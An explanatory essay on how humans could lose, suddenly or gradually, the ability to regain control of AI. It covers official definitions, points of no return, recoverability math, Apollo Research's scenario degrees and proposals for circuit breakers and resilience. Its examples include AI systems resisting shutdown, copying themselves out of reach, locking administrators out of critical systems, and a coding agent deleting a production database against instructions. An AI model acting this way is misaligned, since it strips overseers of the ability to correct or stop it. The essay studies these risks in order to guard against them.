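# Sudden or gradual loss of the ability to regain control of AI

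## What does it mean to lose the ability to regain control of AI?

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. In some accounts, people lose control at a decisive moment, after which nothing they do can restore it. In others, people hand decisions over to AI a few at a time over years and eventually find that they cannot take them back.

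Experts disagree about whether a loss of control will happen. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some researchers consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving.

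### Misaligned AI and loss of control

Most accounts start from misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose aims or behaviour conflict with what the people responsible for it want. Developers can build such a system unintentionally. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin, which at first was always in the same spot, and the system learned to go to that spot. When the coin was somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

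A confused game-player is not a threat, because researchers can stop the game. Much more capable systems are a concern because they might have reason to prevent people from stopping them. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, so avoiding being switched off helps it achieve its goal. Some mathematical models support this reasoning for sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems. However, key models assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. This assumption is wrong, so the models do not show that such behaviour is likely in practice.

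Humans could also lose control of AI without misalignment. Someone could instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Control could also lapse without any resistance from the AI. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI can by itself cause humans to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

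### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that people who want to reduce these risks should treat the point of no return as their deadline. This is the time after which people can no longer significantly change the outcome. It may come years before an AI takeover, when an AI or a group of AIs has firm political control of the world, gives humans orders and holds a monopoly on violence. It may also come years before such milestones as the deployment of superhuman AI or a doubling of the world economy within four years. Kokotajlo had repeatedly made this point to people who, when discussing careers, reasoned that a plan is a bad one if AI takes over before it pays off.

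Kokotajlo gave three examples of a world in which it is already too late. In one, a superhuman AI exists but is still isolated, and nobody knows how to align it (make its aims match what people want). Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there is not enough time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned AI, which only another unaligned AI could oppose. The conquest of the world might take years, but on his account the outcome is already decided.

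Or suppose there is no superhuman AI. Many weak, specialised systems work throughout the economy and have begun to speed up progress. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. The people who want to intervene wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

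Kokotajlo's remaining example involves even less advanced AI, which is not yet very capable except at persuasion. In this scenario, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Alternatively, he added, the community of people working on AI risk might have fallen apart or become worse at seeking the truth.

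No AI holds political power in any of these worlds. People have lost mainly the ability to influence one another. They cannot persuade some rivals in time or get some governments to act.

Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord in support, who had said much the same about threats to humanity's survival in general. Ord drew a comparison with climate change, whose effects lag so far behind its causes that people could pass the point of no return well before the damage arrives. He advised focusing on the "time of action", when people can still act, rather than the time of the event.

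Kokotajlo described the date that matters both as the date on which it is too late to change the direction of events and as the date on which people have "significantly less influence" than they used to. These are different dates, because a group can lose half its influence and still have enough left to change course. He closed the post by admitting that influence might disappear over several years rather than in one day, and that the loss may have begun years ago. One critic thought this admission should have been the main point, not an afterthought. Gradual loss fits the examples of the profitable AI economy and the ruined public debate, which both describe conditions that take years to develop.

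### Three official definitions

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be hard to reverse. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* include some degree of irreversibility, but the European Union's definition does not.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues instead describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", but they keep the earlier wording in the executive summary and glossary.

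Whether a situation counts as loss of control can depend on which of the two wordings is used. Suppose misaligned AI agents have spread through the computers that run a country's electricity grid, and engineers know they can remove them by shutting the grid down for three months. Because the shutdown would be ruinous, this counts as loss of control if the test is whether regaining control is "extremely costly", but arguably not if the test is whether there is "no clear path" to regaining it. Now suppose nobody knows how to remove the agents until, a week later, a technician happens to find an easy fix. There was no clear path during that week, but regaining control was never especially costly. "No clear path" depends partly on what people know, whereas "extremely costly" concerns the cost of regaining control, without specifying how high it must be.

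The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, available in English on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines the risk of loss of control as one of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition does not depend on whether humans can regain that ability. If a developer could not shut a model down on Monday but managed it without much trouble on Tuesday, control was lost in the Code's sense but in neither sense of the *International AI Safety Report*.

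The Code addresses irreversibility in an appendix, which lists six characteristics that help companies recognise a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most capable models that can spread at scale. One is "Difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers permanent changes and those that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to undo. Another is "High velocity", for risks that can materialise faster than people can respond. Speed and irreversibility are therefore separate characteristics, and a risk can have either without the other.

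A broad definition suits regulators, who want companies to examine the problem while it is still small and fixable, whereas a narrow one covers only the outcome that alarms people most. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, found both kinds of definition in the wider literature and proposed three degrees of severity: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

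### Recoverability

All three definitions are binary, so a situation either meets them or does not. To ask whether control would be lost suddenly or gradually, we need a quantity that can fall. Recoverability is how likely people are to regain control if they start trying at a given time, and what they would have to sacrifice to do so.

The chance of regaining control often depends on how much people are willing to lose in the attempt. Let R(t, c) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if it starts at time t and people accept losses of up to c, counting money, services and lives. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system misbehaves in a single data centre, and switching the building off gives a 95% chance of regaining control with the loss of one day's business. Five years later, the same system also runs payments and hospital supplies across a continent. People may still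 have a 95% chance if they accept months without either service, but only a 10% chance if they accept no more than one day's lost business. Regaining control is "extremely costly" when R is high only for losses that people would hardly ever accept, and "impossible" when R is close to zero for any loss. A point of no return is a time after which R stays too low to matter for any loss people could bear.

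Recoverability describes what would happen if society tried to regain control, so it can be high in a society that never tries, because nobody has noticed the problem or nobody can agree on what to do. It also depends on who is trying. In Kokotajlo's profitable AI economy, all of humanity might well succeed if it tried to switch the systems off, but the minority who want to do so have almost no chance. Kokotajlo had that minority in mind, since he defined the point of no return by what "we AI risk reducers" are still able to do.

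The ability to regain control does not have to decline, either. The better the oversight, the more capable an AI system must be to escape it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also points out that some advances in AI could help people oversee other AI systems.

If recoverability falls, it can do so in two ways. With a sharp threshold, it drops from high to near zero in a short period. With gradual erosion, it declines over a long period, and no single step accounts for most of the loss. For example, again with invented numbers, the chance of regaining control with a fixed amount of effort and disruption might fall from 95% to 5% over ten years. In the sharp threshold case, it stays at 95% for six years and then falls to 5% within a week. In the gradual case, it falls by nine percentage points every year.

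The difference affects when to act. With a sharp threshold, an attempt to regain control is as likely to succeed in year five as in year one, but nearly worthless in year seven. With gradual erosion, each year of delay lowers the chance of success, which is still 23% after eight years. A similar contrast appears in the literature between sudden "decisive" and gradual "accumulative" scenarios, though these terms are not standard.

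### Four things that people often confuse

People who argue over whether the loss would be "sudden" may be thinking of how fast AI improves, how fast harm unfolds, how fast recoverability falls, or how vague the word "unrecoverable" is.

How fast recoverability falls depends heavily on where people deploy AI systems, not only on how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the processes a system interacts with, the resources and channels it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take. A highly capable model in a sealed test environment may be easier to stop than a less capable one that runs a power grid. Recoverability could fall sharply in a year when AI hardly improved if a government connected it to many critical systems that year. It could also hold steady through a year of rapid progress if safeguards kept up.

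Harm can also occur at a different time from the loss of control. In Kokotajlo's example of an isolated superhuman AI, the outcome is settled long before the damage occurs. Faulty trading software, by contrast, might wreck a market in minutes before the exchange switches it off. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cautions that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". The 2025 edition adds the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

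The precision of a definition doesn't determine whether the ability to regain control of AI is lost suddenly or gradually. No exact number of litres makes a flood, but a dam can still burst in ten minutes. A precisely defined loss can also be gradual. Suppose control counts as "unrecoverable" when the chance of regaining it is below 10%. If that chance falls by nine percentage points a year, it will cross the threshold on a particular day, but it will have barely changed since the day before.

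The release of an open-weight model shows how all four differ. The developer publishes the numbers that store what the model has learned, so anyone can download and run it. Such models, as Bengio and colleagues note, "cannot be recalled once released". AI does not improve on the day of the release, since the developer had the same model the day before. The chance of withdrawing the model falls from near certainty to near zero as soon as enough strangers have copies. Harm may follow in a week, in five years or never. The word "recall" is precise here, because either the developer can get every copy back or it cannot. The developer has permanently lost one remedy, but this is still not loss of control under the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, as long as each copy has a person who runs it and can switch it off.

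## If the chance of recovery falls smoothly, is there still a point of no return?

Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return as a date to plan around. A critic commenting on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* agreed that people have to act before a disaster to prevent it, but saw the point of no return as a planning concept and doubted that any such date exists in the world. If people lose influence over AI little by little, there is probably no single moment when they lose it.

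### The ball and the net

The critic gave the example of a 1 kg ball in free fall. When does it become too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground? Nobody can answer until they know what is available to stop it with. Suppose it is a net that tears if the ball arrives with too much momentum, which is mass multiplied by speed. (The critic gave the strength of the net in units of force. But gravity pulls on the ball with the same force all the way down, so the example needs momentum, which grows.)

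Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so a 1 kg ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. A net that can hold 19.6 kg·m/s can't catch the ball once it has fallen for more than 2 seconds, and for a net that can hold 49 kg·m/s the limit is 5 seconds. If the ball falls from a 200-metre tower, and we ignore air resistance, it lands after about 6.4 seconds with a momentum of about 63 kg·m/s. A net stronger than that could catch it at any height. So the same fall has a point of no return at 2 seconds, at 5 seconds or not at all, depending on the net. The critic concluded that it would be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

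The point of no return for AI could also come at different times for different actors. A research group that can only publish warnings might run out of useful options years before a government that can cut the power to data centres.

A date can depend on the available means without being a matter of opinion. Because the net holds 19.6 kg·m/s, the 2-second limit follows from physics, and someone who owns that net and has no time to buy another should treat 2 seconds as the deadline. The critic's example is therefore a good argument against a single point of no return that everyone shares, but it does not show that a particular group with particular means has none.

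Another commenter pointed out that it is never too late if we count everything anyone could conceivably do, because somebody could always happen to type the complete code of a safe superhuman AI. This does not affect recoverability, because the chance of typing that program by luck is practically zero.

### How Kokotajlo replied

Kokotajlo accepted the ball example but denied making the mistake, since the post's definition already tied the date to a group of people and their influence. The defence is fair, although the definition doesn't specify what means the group has of regaining control. The critic still objected that the title presents "the date" and "the day" as events of the same kind.

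The critic also objected more broadly that influence in real life depends on so many causes that it would be surprising if everything went wrong at one identifiable event. Such an event would need a special explanation. On this view, someone pessimistic about AI should think that people lost most of their chances long ago. They lost some when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks did not discover natural selection.

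Kokotajlo answered that the post meant influence relative to what people have now, and conceded that it had not made this clear. The point of no return is then the time when people have lost most of the influence they have today. This definition rules out a point of no return in the past, such as in the time of the Greeks.

This answers the historical examples but creates another difficulty, because the date can move. Suppose a group loses about a fifth of its influence every year, so that it loses 90% in ten years. If its point of no return is the date when it will have lost 90% of its current influence, that date is now ten years away. In five years the group will have about 32% of today's influence, but if it recalculates the date from what it has left, the date will still be ten years away, and the same will be true every time it recalculates.

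That hardly matters to someone choosing a career this year, the kind of decision that prompted the post. But to compare forecasts made in different years, or to say whether the world has already passed the point of no return, people need a fixed standard, such as a 10% chance that an attempt to regain control would succeed.

Kokotajlo offered to label the idea a "clarifying toy model" if the post got further in that year's review of old posts, but did not think a paragraph or two about maps and territories would have improved it much. The critic saw a substantive difference in worldview. Part of that difference is factual: how quickly do people lose their ability to change the outcome? The critic's picture of a continuum doesn't settle this, because a smooth fall from 95% to 5% could take a decade or a month.

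### Smooth does not mean slow

A standard S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, shows this well. Fix the losses that people are willing to accept, so that R, the chance of regaining control, depends only on the starting time t:

R(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − m)/s))

Here m is the time at which the chance is 50%, and s, measured in years, sets how slowly it falls. The term exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. R is close to 100% long before m and close to zero long after it. The curve has no jump or corner for any value of s.

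We can compare fast and slow declines by their transition width, the time recoverability takes to fall from 90% to 10%. The width is easiest to calculate using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this model the odds equal exp(−(t − m)/s), so they shrink by a factor of e every s years. Falling from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) means shrinking by a factor of 81, which takes s × ln 81, or about 4.4s, years.

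The transition width is about 80 days if s is 0.05 years and about 8.8 years if s is 2 years. On the steepest day, the chance of recovery drops by about 1.4 percentage points on the fast curve and about 0.03 on the slow one. Both curves are smooth, but most governments could not pass a law within the 80 days of the fast one.

The critic was right that a sharp threshold would need a special explanation, in the sense that something must make s small. But that explanation only has to show why the chance of regaining control would fall so quickly, and it can do so without a single event that suddenly changes the world from one state to another.

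### Comparing the decline with the response

Whether 80 days is short depends on how quickly people can react. Response time is the time they need to notice a danger, agree on it and act. Suppose it is six months, starting on the day recoverability falls to 90%. By the time people act, the chance of success has dropped to about 0.04% on the fast curve. On the slow curve, it is still about 88%, so the delay makes little difference.

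The same calculation works for any width. If people start to react when the chance of recovery is 90%, the odds of recovery when they act are 9 × 81^(−T/W), where T is the response time and W is the transition width. When T equals W, the odds are 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance. A smooth decline therefore acts as a threshold when its transition width is shorter than the response time, because the chance falls below 10% before people can act.

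| Transition width | Chance of success after a six-month response |
|---|---|
| 80 days | 0.04% |
| 6 months | 10% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 75% |
| 8.8 years | 88% |

The choice of 90% and 10% is arbitrary, and a decline that narrowly passes the test can still be very harmful. If the width is one year, people who take six months to respond lose almost half of their chance of recovery. The response time must also include the time it takes to notice the problem. If people take another six months to recognise the decline, the total response time is one year, and the chance in that row is 10% instead of 50%.

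Whether a decline is too fast depends on how quickly a group can respond. If engineers have the authority to shut a system down within a day, the chance of recovery falls by only about half a percentage point while they respond, even on the 80-day curve. If the only workable response is a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, the chance would be about 6% by the time the treaty took effect, even on the 8.8-year curve, which looks gentle. On the same curve, the point of no return comes later for groups that can respond faster.

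The model leaves out the important possibility that the chance of recovery can rise again. For example, it could fall to 8% because governments cannot trace copies of a dangerous system, then climb to 40% three years later because somebody invents a way to trace them. The situation would have looked hopeless to anyone who had to act when the chance was 8%, but that was not a point of no return, because the chance did not stay low.

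### An unknown threshold looks like a gradual decline

So far, the curve has described how the chance of recovery actually changes. People's estimates of that chance can fall smoothly even when the actual chance drops suddenly, because the estimates also reflect what people don't know.

Suppose an AI system will at some point become able to copy itself to places where nobody can reach it. An attempt to shut it down is certain to work before that moment and cannot work afterwards. All anyone knows about the timing is that the moment is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. After four years, there is a 40% chance that it has already come, so an attempt has a 60% chance of success. That chance falls to 50% after five years and 40% after six.

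In another hypothetical case, there is no such moment. The system spreads steadily into more companies and countries, and each attempt to remove it depends partly on luck. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls by ten percentage points a year for ten years. In year 4, it is again 60%.

For one attempt at any chosen date, the two situations give the same chance of success, so nobody could tell them apart from those percentages alone. A smooth forecast is therefore poor evidence of a smooth decline. Suppose ten experts are each certain that humanity will lose the ability to regain control in a single day, but each names a different year, from year 1 to year 10. Averaged across the experts, the chance that humanity can still regain control falls by ten percentage points every year, although none of them believes in a gradual decline.

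The logistic curve has the same ambiguity. A curve with a width of 8.8 years could describe a slow loss of recoverability, or the beliefs of someone who expects a sudden loss but does not know the date to within several years. The width test gives the wrong answer if we apply it to that person's beliefs. They might compare 8.8 years with a response time of six months and conclude that there will be plenty of time to react once the decline begins, when there will be none if the loss happens in a single day.

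A total that falls smoothly can also hide sudden losses even when nothing is unknown. Suppose ten countries each depend on a separate AI system, and every year one more country suddenly becomes unable to switch its system off. The share of countries that can still do so falls gradually from ten out of ten to zero, but each country goes from full control to none overnight. A country's leader should prepare for a sudden loss, while an international body that watches the total would see a steady trend.

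### What a failed attempt reveals

The unknown threshold and the gradual decline have different implications once people can try to regain control more than once. Suppose they make two attempts in quick succession in year 4.

Under the gradual decline, each attempt has a 60% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both fail and an 84% chance that at least one succeeds. A third attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to about 94%.

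Under the unknown threshold, the second attempt doesn't help, because the first works if the threshold has not yet passed and both fail if it has. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays at 60%, no matter how many attempts there are.

The best response to a failed attempt therefore depends on how the chance of recovery falls. If it falls gradually, people who fail once were unlucky and still have a 60% chance if they try again at once. If it drops at a threshold, the same failure means it is too late, and they would do better to protect themselves from the consequences.

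They cannot work out from the first failure which of these situations they are in. It had a 40% probability in both, so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. The next attempt has a 60% chance of working in one situation and no chance in the other, so for that person its overall chance is now 30%.

Each further failure is evidence for a threshold, because it is certain if there is a threshold and only 40% likely if the decline is gradual. After two failures, the probability of a threshold rises from 50% to about 71%, and the chance that a third attempt will work falls to about 17%. After three failures, the probability of a threshold is about 86%, and the chance that a fourth attempt will work is about 8%. It may still make sense to continue if another attempt takes few resources, but it is less likely to work than someone who believed only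 in the gradual decline would expect.

The 84% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, an assumption that easily fails. If engineers send the same faulty shutdown command twice, the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Attempts that use different methods and different teams are closer to independent. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for example if a misaligned system detects it and moves to other computers.

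People can also learn from a successful test. Suppose that in year 4 they test whether they can still shut the system down by trying to turn it off briefly, and that the test perfectly reflects what would happen in an emergency. If the loss is sudden, a success means the threshold lies in the remaining six years, so the chance that it is still ahead in year 5 is five out of six, or 83%, compared with 50% without the test. If the decline is gradual, success in year 4 was partly luck, and the chance of recovery in year 5 is still 50%. Real tests are less reliable, because a system that lets engineers shut it down for an hour might resist if they tried to shut it down for good.

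### Is a vague boundary a real boundary?

If the chance of recovery falls slowly, people who know the exact curve may still disagree about when the situation became unrecoverable, because "unrecoverable" does not specify how low the chance must be.

Philosophers have studied this kind of problem since ancient Greece. The sorites paradox, traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus, takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap surely leaves a heap. But if we apply that rule repeatedly, we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap too.

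The same reasoning works for the loss of control. With a 95% chance of success, the situation is clearly recoverable. It also seems that one day cannot make a recoverable situation unrecoverable, since even the worst day on the slow curve lowers the chance by only 0.03 percentage points. After about 5,500 days, the chance has fallen to 1%. If no single day made the situation unrecoverable, it must still be recoverable, which is hard to believe.

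Epistemicists, of whom the philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that one of the steps is false. Some particular grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, but we cannot find out which. In the case of AI, there would be a last day on which the situation was recoverable, but studying the curve could not reveal it. Many people find this hard to believe. Nobody who uses the word "heap" ever settled on an exact number, so it is hard to see what could make the word fit 4,312 grains but not 4,311.

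Supervaluationists think instead that our use of the word "unrecoverable" doesn't settle where the line falls. We could acceptably draw it in many places, such as at a 20% chance of success or at 1%. A statement is true if it is true wherever we acceptably draw the line, false if it is false wherever we acceptably draw it, and otherwise neither. "There was a last recoverable day" is then true, since there is such a day wherever we draw the line. But it isn't the same day each time, so we can't truly say of any particular day that it was the last. This view keeps the ordinary rules of logic, although it has the strange result that a boundary exists without having a definite place.

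Another approach allows statements to be partly true, so that "the situation is recoverable" could become gradually less true as the chance of success falls. This degree of truth is different from the chance of success. If the chance is 60%, an attempt might well fail, but a statement that is 60% true describes a case that would still be borderline even if nobody were uncertain about anything.

The epistemicist's hidden boundary is a very different danger from the unknown threshold described above. When people cross an unknown threshold, an attempt to regain control that would have worked the day before will fail. When they cross the epistemicist's boundary on the slow curve, the correct word for the situation changes, but the chance of success changes by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most. Someone who believes in that boundary therefore has no reason to fear the day after it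 more than the day before.

If the chance of recovery falls quickly enough, a vague definition of "unrecoverable" can still give a fairly definite date. Suppose that any threshold between a 20% and a 1% chance of success is acceptable. On the curve with a width of 8.8 years, the strictest and loosest definitions give dates about 6.4 years apart. On the curve with a width of 80 days, the dates are about 59 days apart.

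If an AI takeover means firm political control, as it does in Kokotajlo's post, its date can be just as vague as that of the point of no return. Historians usually date the fall of the Western Roman Empire to 476, when Odoacer deposed the emperor Romulus Augustulus, although by then the western emperors had already lost Africa, Britain and most of Gaul. This weakens the contrast drawn by the critic under the post, who thought that a takeover is a physical event with a definite date, whereas the date of the point of no return depends on further assumptions. The critic may be right if the takeover is sudden.

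## When does "very costly to reverse" become "impossible"?

People often call something impossible when they mean that it would require too much sacrifice. The difference matters with AI because a disaster may persuade people to make sacrifices they reject today, but that won't help if no remedy exists.

This distinction is also unclear in other fields. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes path dependency as past decisions making some later choices more expensive, and lock-in as past decisions making the alternatives "effectively" inaccessible. "Effectively" could mean that the alternatives no longer exist or only that they cost more than anyone will pay.

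### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues sorted loss-of-control scenarios by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage.

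They placed these 12 scenarios on a graph of severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up.

Based on the graph, they proposed three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain, as when an AI coding system wiped a production database after users had told it not to change anything. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation.

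In one of the bounded scenarios, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. At first there is no clear way to regain control. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow.

Stix and colleagues say the boundaries between the degrees are inexact. The scales are also arbitrary. Both run from 0, for damage of $1, to 100, for damage of $550 trillion, and each point multiplies the damage by the same factor. Deviations end at about 62, or $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. The remaining 38 points cover a nearly 400,000-fold increase in damage.

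A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes, so each scenario's severity score equals its persistence score. The graph therefore cannot show a nuisance program that nobody can remove, or a disaster that engineers can stop in a minute. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them close enough for these 12 scenarios. Even so, the damage an AI does is a poor guide to the cost of regaining control, because an AI that ruins a country's banks may still be easy to switch off.

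They also left out gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, because they considered it too uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could permanently lose their influence over the future while remaining alive and prosperous. That loss would be hard to classify anyway, because it would be too permanent to count as bounded but arguably not severe enough to count as strict.

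### Moving a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly"

The taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first kind, but they have to prevent the second, because no response can help once it happens.

The responses vary enormously in how much damage they do. The mildest disrupt at most one data centre. More drastic ones shut down networks and groups of data centres. The most extreme cut off electricity and industrial production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies. Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should take a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would do. This sets a sensible upper limit on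 the damage people should accept to regain control, though a frightened or divided government might choose a very different limit.

He also argues that investing in resilience can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, robots could need regular authorisation from human-controlled computers, enforced by hardware that software cannot override. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network. He reasons that even a superhuman AI cannot break the laws of physics or mathematics, so people don't have to outsmart it.

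This is plausible, but the examples assume that systems that are secure today would also resist a superhuman AI, and an AI that cannot override a lock might still persuade the person with the key. People also have to install these safeguards before the emergency. Resilience can make a future emergency less hopeless, but that doesn't mean people could get out of one in which regaining control is already impossible.

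Gruetzemacher recommends another kind of resilience, which makes the response itself less harmful. If a country has stockpiled food and medicine, a month without electricity kills fewer people, and its leaders are more likely to order the shutdown. This reduces the losses from an existing way of regaining control to a level people would accept, rather than creating a new way.

### What would trip a circuit breaker?

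Gruetzemacher divides the "extremely costly" scenarios into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which control lapses for structural reasons. He classes gradual disempowerment as accidental. He recommends step-by-step escalation for adversarial scenarios and automatic circuit breakers for accidental ones.

Circuit breakers already exist in other fields. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Gruetzemacher explains that breakers suit problems where things move too fast or are too tightly connected, because a pause gives people time to investigate and restart.

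In one form of gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", people come to depend on AI over several years while their skills fade and oversight weakens. It is hard to say what event would trip a breaker in this case. A breaker that halts trading when prices fall by 7% in a day would never trip if prices fell by 0.1% every trading day, even though they would drop by about 22% in a year. Similarly, if a hospital hands another 1% of its diagnoses to AI each month, no single month's change is large enough to cause alarm.

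The hospital could instead set its breaker to trip at a fixed level, such as when fewer than a fifth of its doctors can make a diagnosis without AI. But disconnecting the AI then would leave patients with doctors who mostly cannot diagnose them. A stock exchange can reopen soon after a halt because its traders still know how to trade, but the hospital would probably have to reconnect the AI and would be as dependent on it as before.

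Some of the measures that Gruetzemacher counts as circuit breakers, such as compulsory human checks on automated decisions, could slow the loss of skill, but they would work as permanent rules rather than emergency switches. His proposals for resilience are therefore better suited to gradual disempowerment. For example, hospitals could require doctors to practise regularly without AI. He acknowledges that the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation needs more work, and his framework doesn't cover how to detect incidents.

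### When the price exceeds what society will pay

Regaining control can become too costly without becoming impossible. If the cost is 1 unit today and grows by 40% a year as people rely more on AI, it will be 1.4^t after t years and will reach a limit L after ln L / ln 1.4 years.

Suppose society will pay at most 30 to regain control. The cost reaches that limit after about 10 years. Every method that worked the year before still works, but people are no longer willing to pay for any of them. If a shock then makes them willing to pay 300, the cost doesn't reach the new limit until about year 17.

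People also cannot give up more than they have, and no shock can raise that limit. If everything they could give up is worth 1,000, regaining control becomes impossible after about 20.5 years.

| Most that society will or can pay | When the cost reaches it |
|---|---|
| 30 (before the shock) | 10.1 years |
| 300 (after the shock) | 17.0 years |
| 1,000 (everything it has) | 20.5 years |

In this example, regaining control goes from "very costly" to "impossible" when the cost exceeds what people have, about ten years after it exceeds what they are willing to spend. It can also become impossible much earlier, however much people would spend or sacrifice, if an AI blocks every method they could use.

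If the cost grows by 40% a year, a tenfold increase in what society will pay gains only about seven years. Slowing that growth to 20% can gain more time, because the cost then takes almost 19 years to reach 30, even without a shock.

The timing of the shock matters too. In year 12 the cost is about 57, which is too high for a society that will accept at most 30 but well within the limit for one that will accept 300. By year 18 the cost is about 427, so a shock that raises the limit to 300 comes too late. A shock in year 12 could also fail if the fear fades too soon. If regaining control takes three years and the limit drops back to 30 after one, people may stop before they finish.

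### Hard and soft points of no return

Gabriel Alfour draws a similar distinction in an essay on AI timelines. The hard point of no return comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off in theory but will not, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or even people's romantic lives depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first, that it is about as irreversible as the hard one, and that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to it.

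In the example, society reaches a soft point in year 10. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that people can be technically able to stop a system yet be under strong pressure to keep it running. Backup systems and staff who keep their old skills reduce that pressure because they make an interruption less harmful.

A commenter objected that governments may have no interest in stopping AI now, develop one later and then lose it again, so it is hard to see what makes this a point of no return. The commenter suggested, for example, that voters might elect an anti-AI government if AI destroyed enough jobs and the state did too little to help, but admitted that such a government might still fail.

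Alfour replied that the essay should have been clearer. The soft point is a time when everything is so captive that there is no "independent will to govern left", rather than a time when nobody happens to want regulation.

This answers the objection but makes the soft point much harder to reach. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. At the hard point, people may still set the goal of switching AI off but cannot achieve it, whereas at the soft point in Alfour's reply, they have lost the ability to set that goal. A society that refuses to pay more than 30 has not lost that ability if a disaster would change its mind.

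So the test is whether a disaster would raise the limit to 300. If it would, the political will was only dormant. If the companies and officials who benefit from AI could keep the limit at 30 whatever happened, Alfour's term fits. The essay does not show that this second situation is likely, so it does not establish that the soft point is as irreversible as the hard one.

People also cannot count on a shock to warn them in time. *My AI Opinions*, by the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, defines the point of no return as the point when AI either could eliminate humanity at once or controls so much of the government and economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. He gives a 50% chance that, before that point, some AI disaster or near-disaster will scare people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did. That is one person's rough guess,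 and even a frightened public might choose the wrong remedy.

### Can recoverability rise again?

Regaining control can become easier as well as harder. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) describes a model of a company that always chooses the cheapest worker, after allowing for risk. Once AI is cheaper than a particular employee, the company never gives the job back, provided that the employee's costs and the company's constraints stay the same and switching costs nothing. The automation may become reversible if the employee learns new skills, the AI becomes riskier or the government changes the rules.

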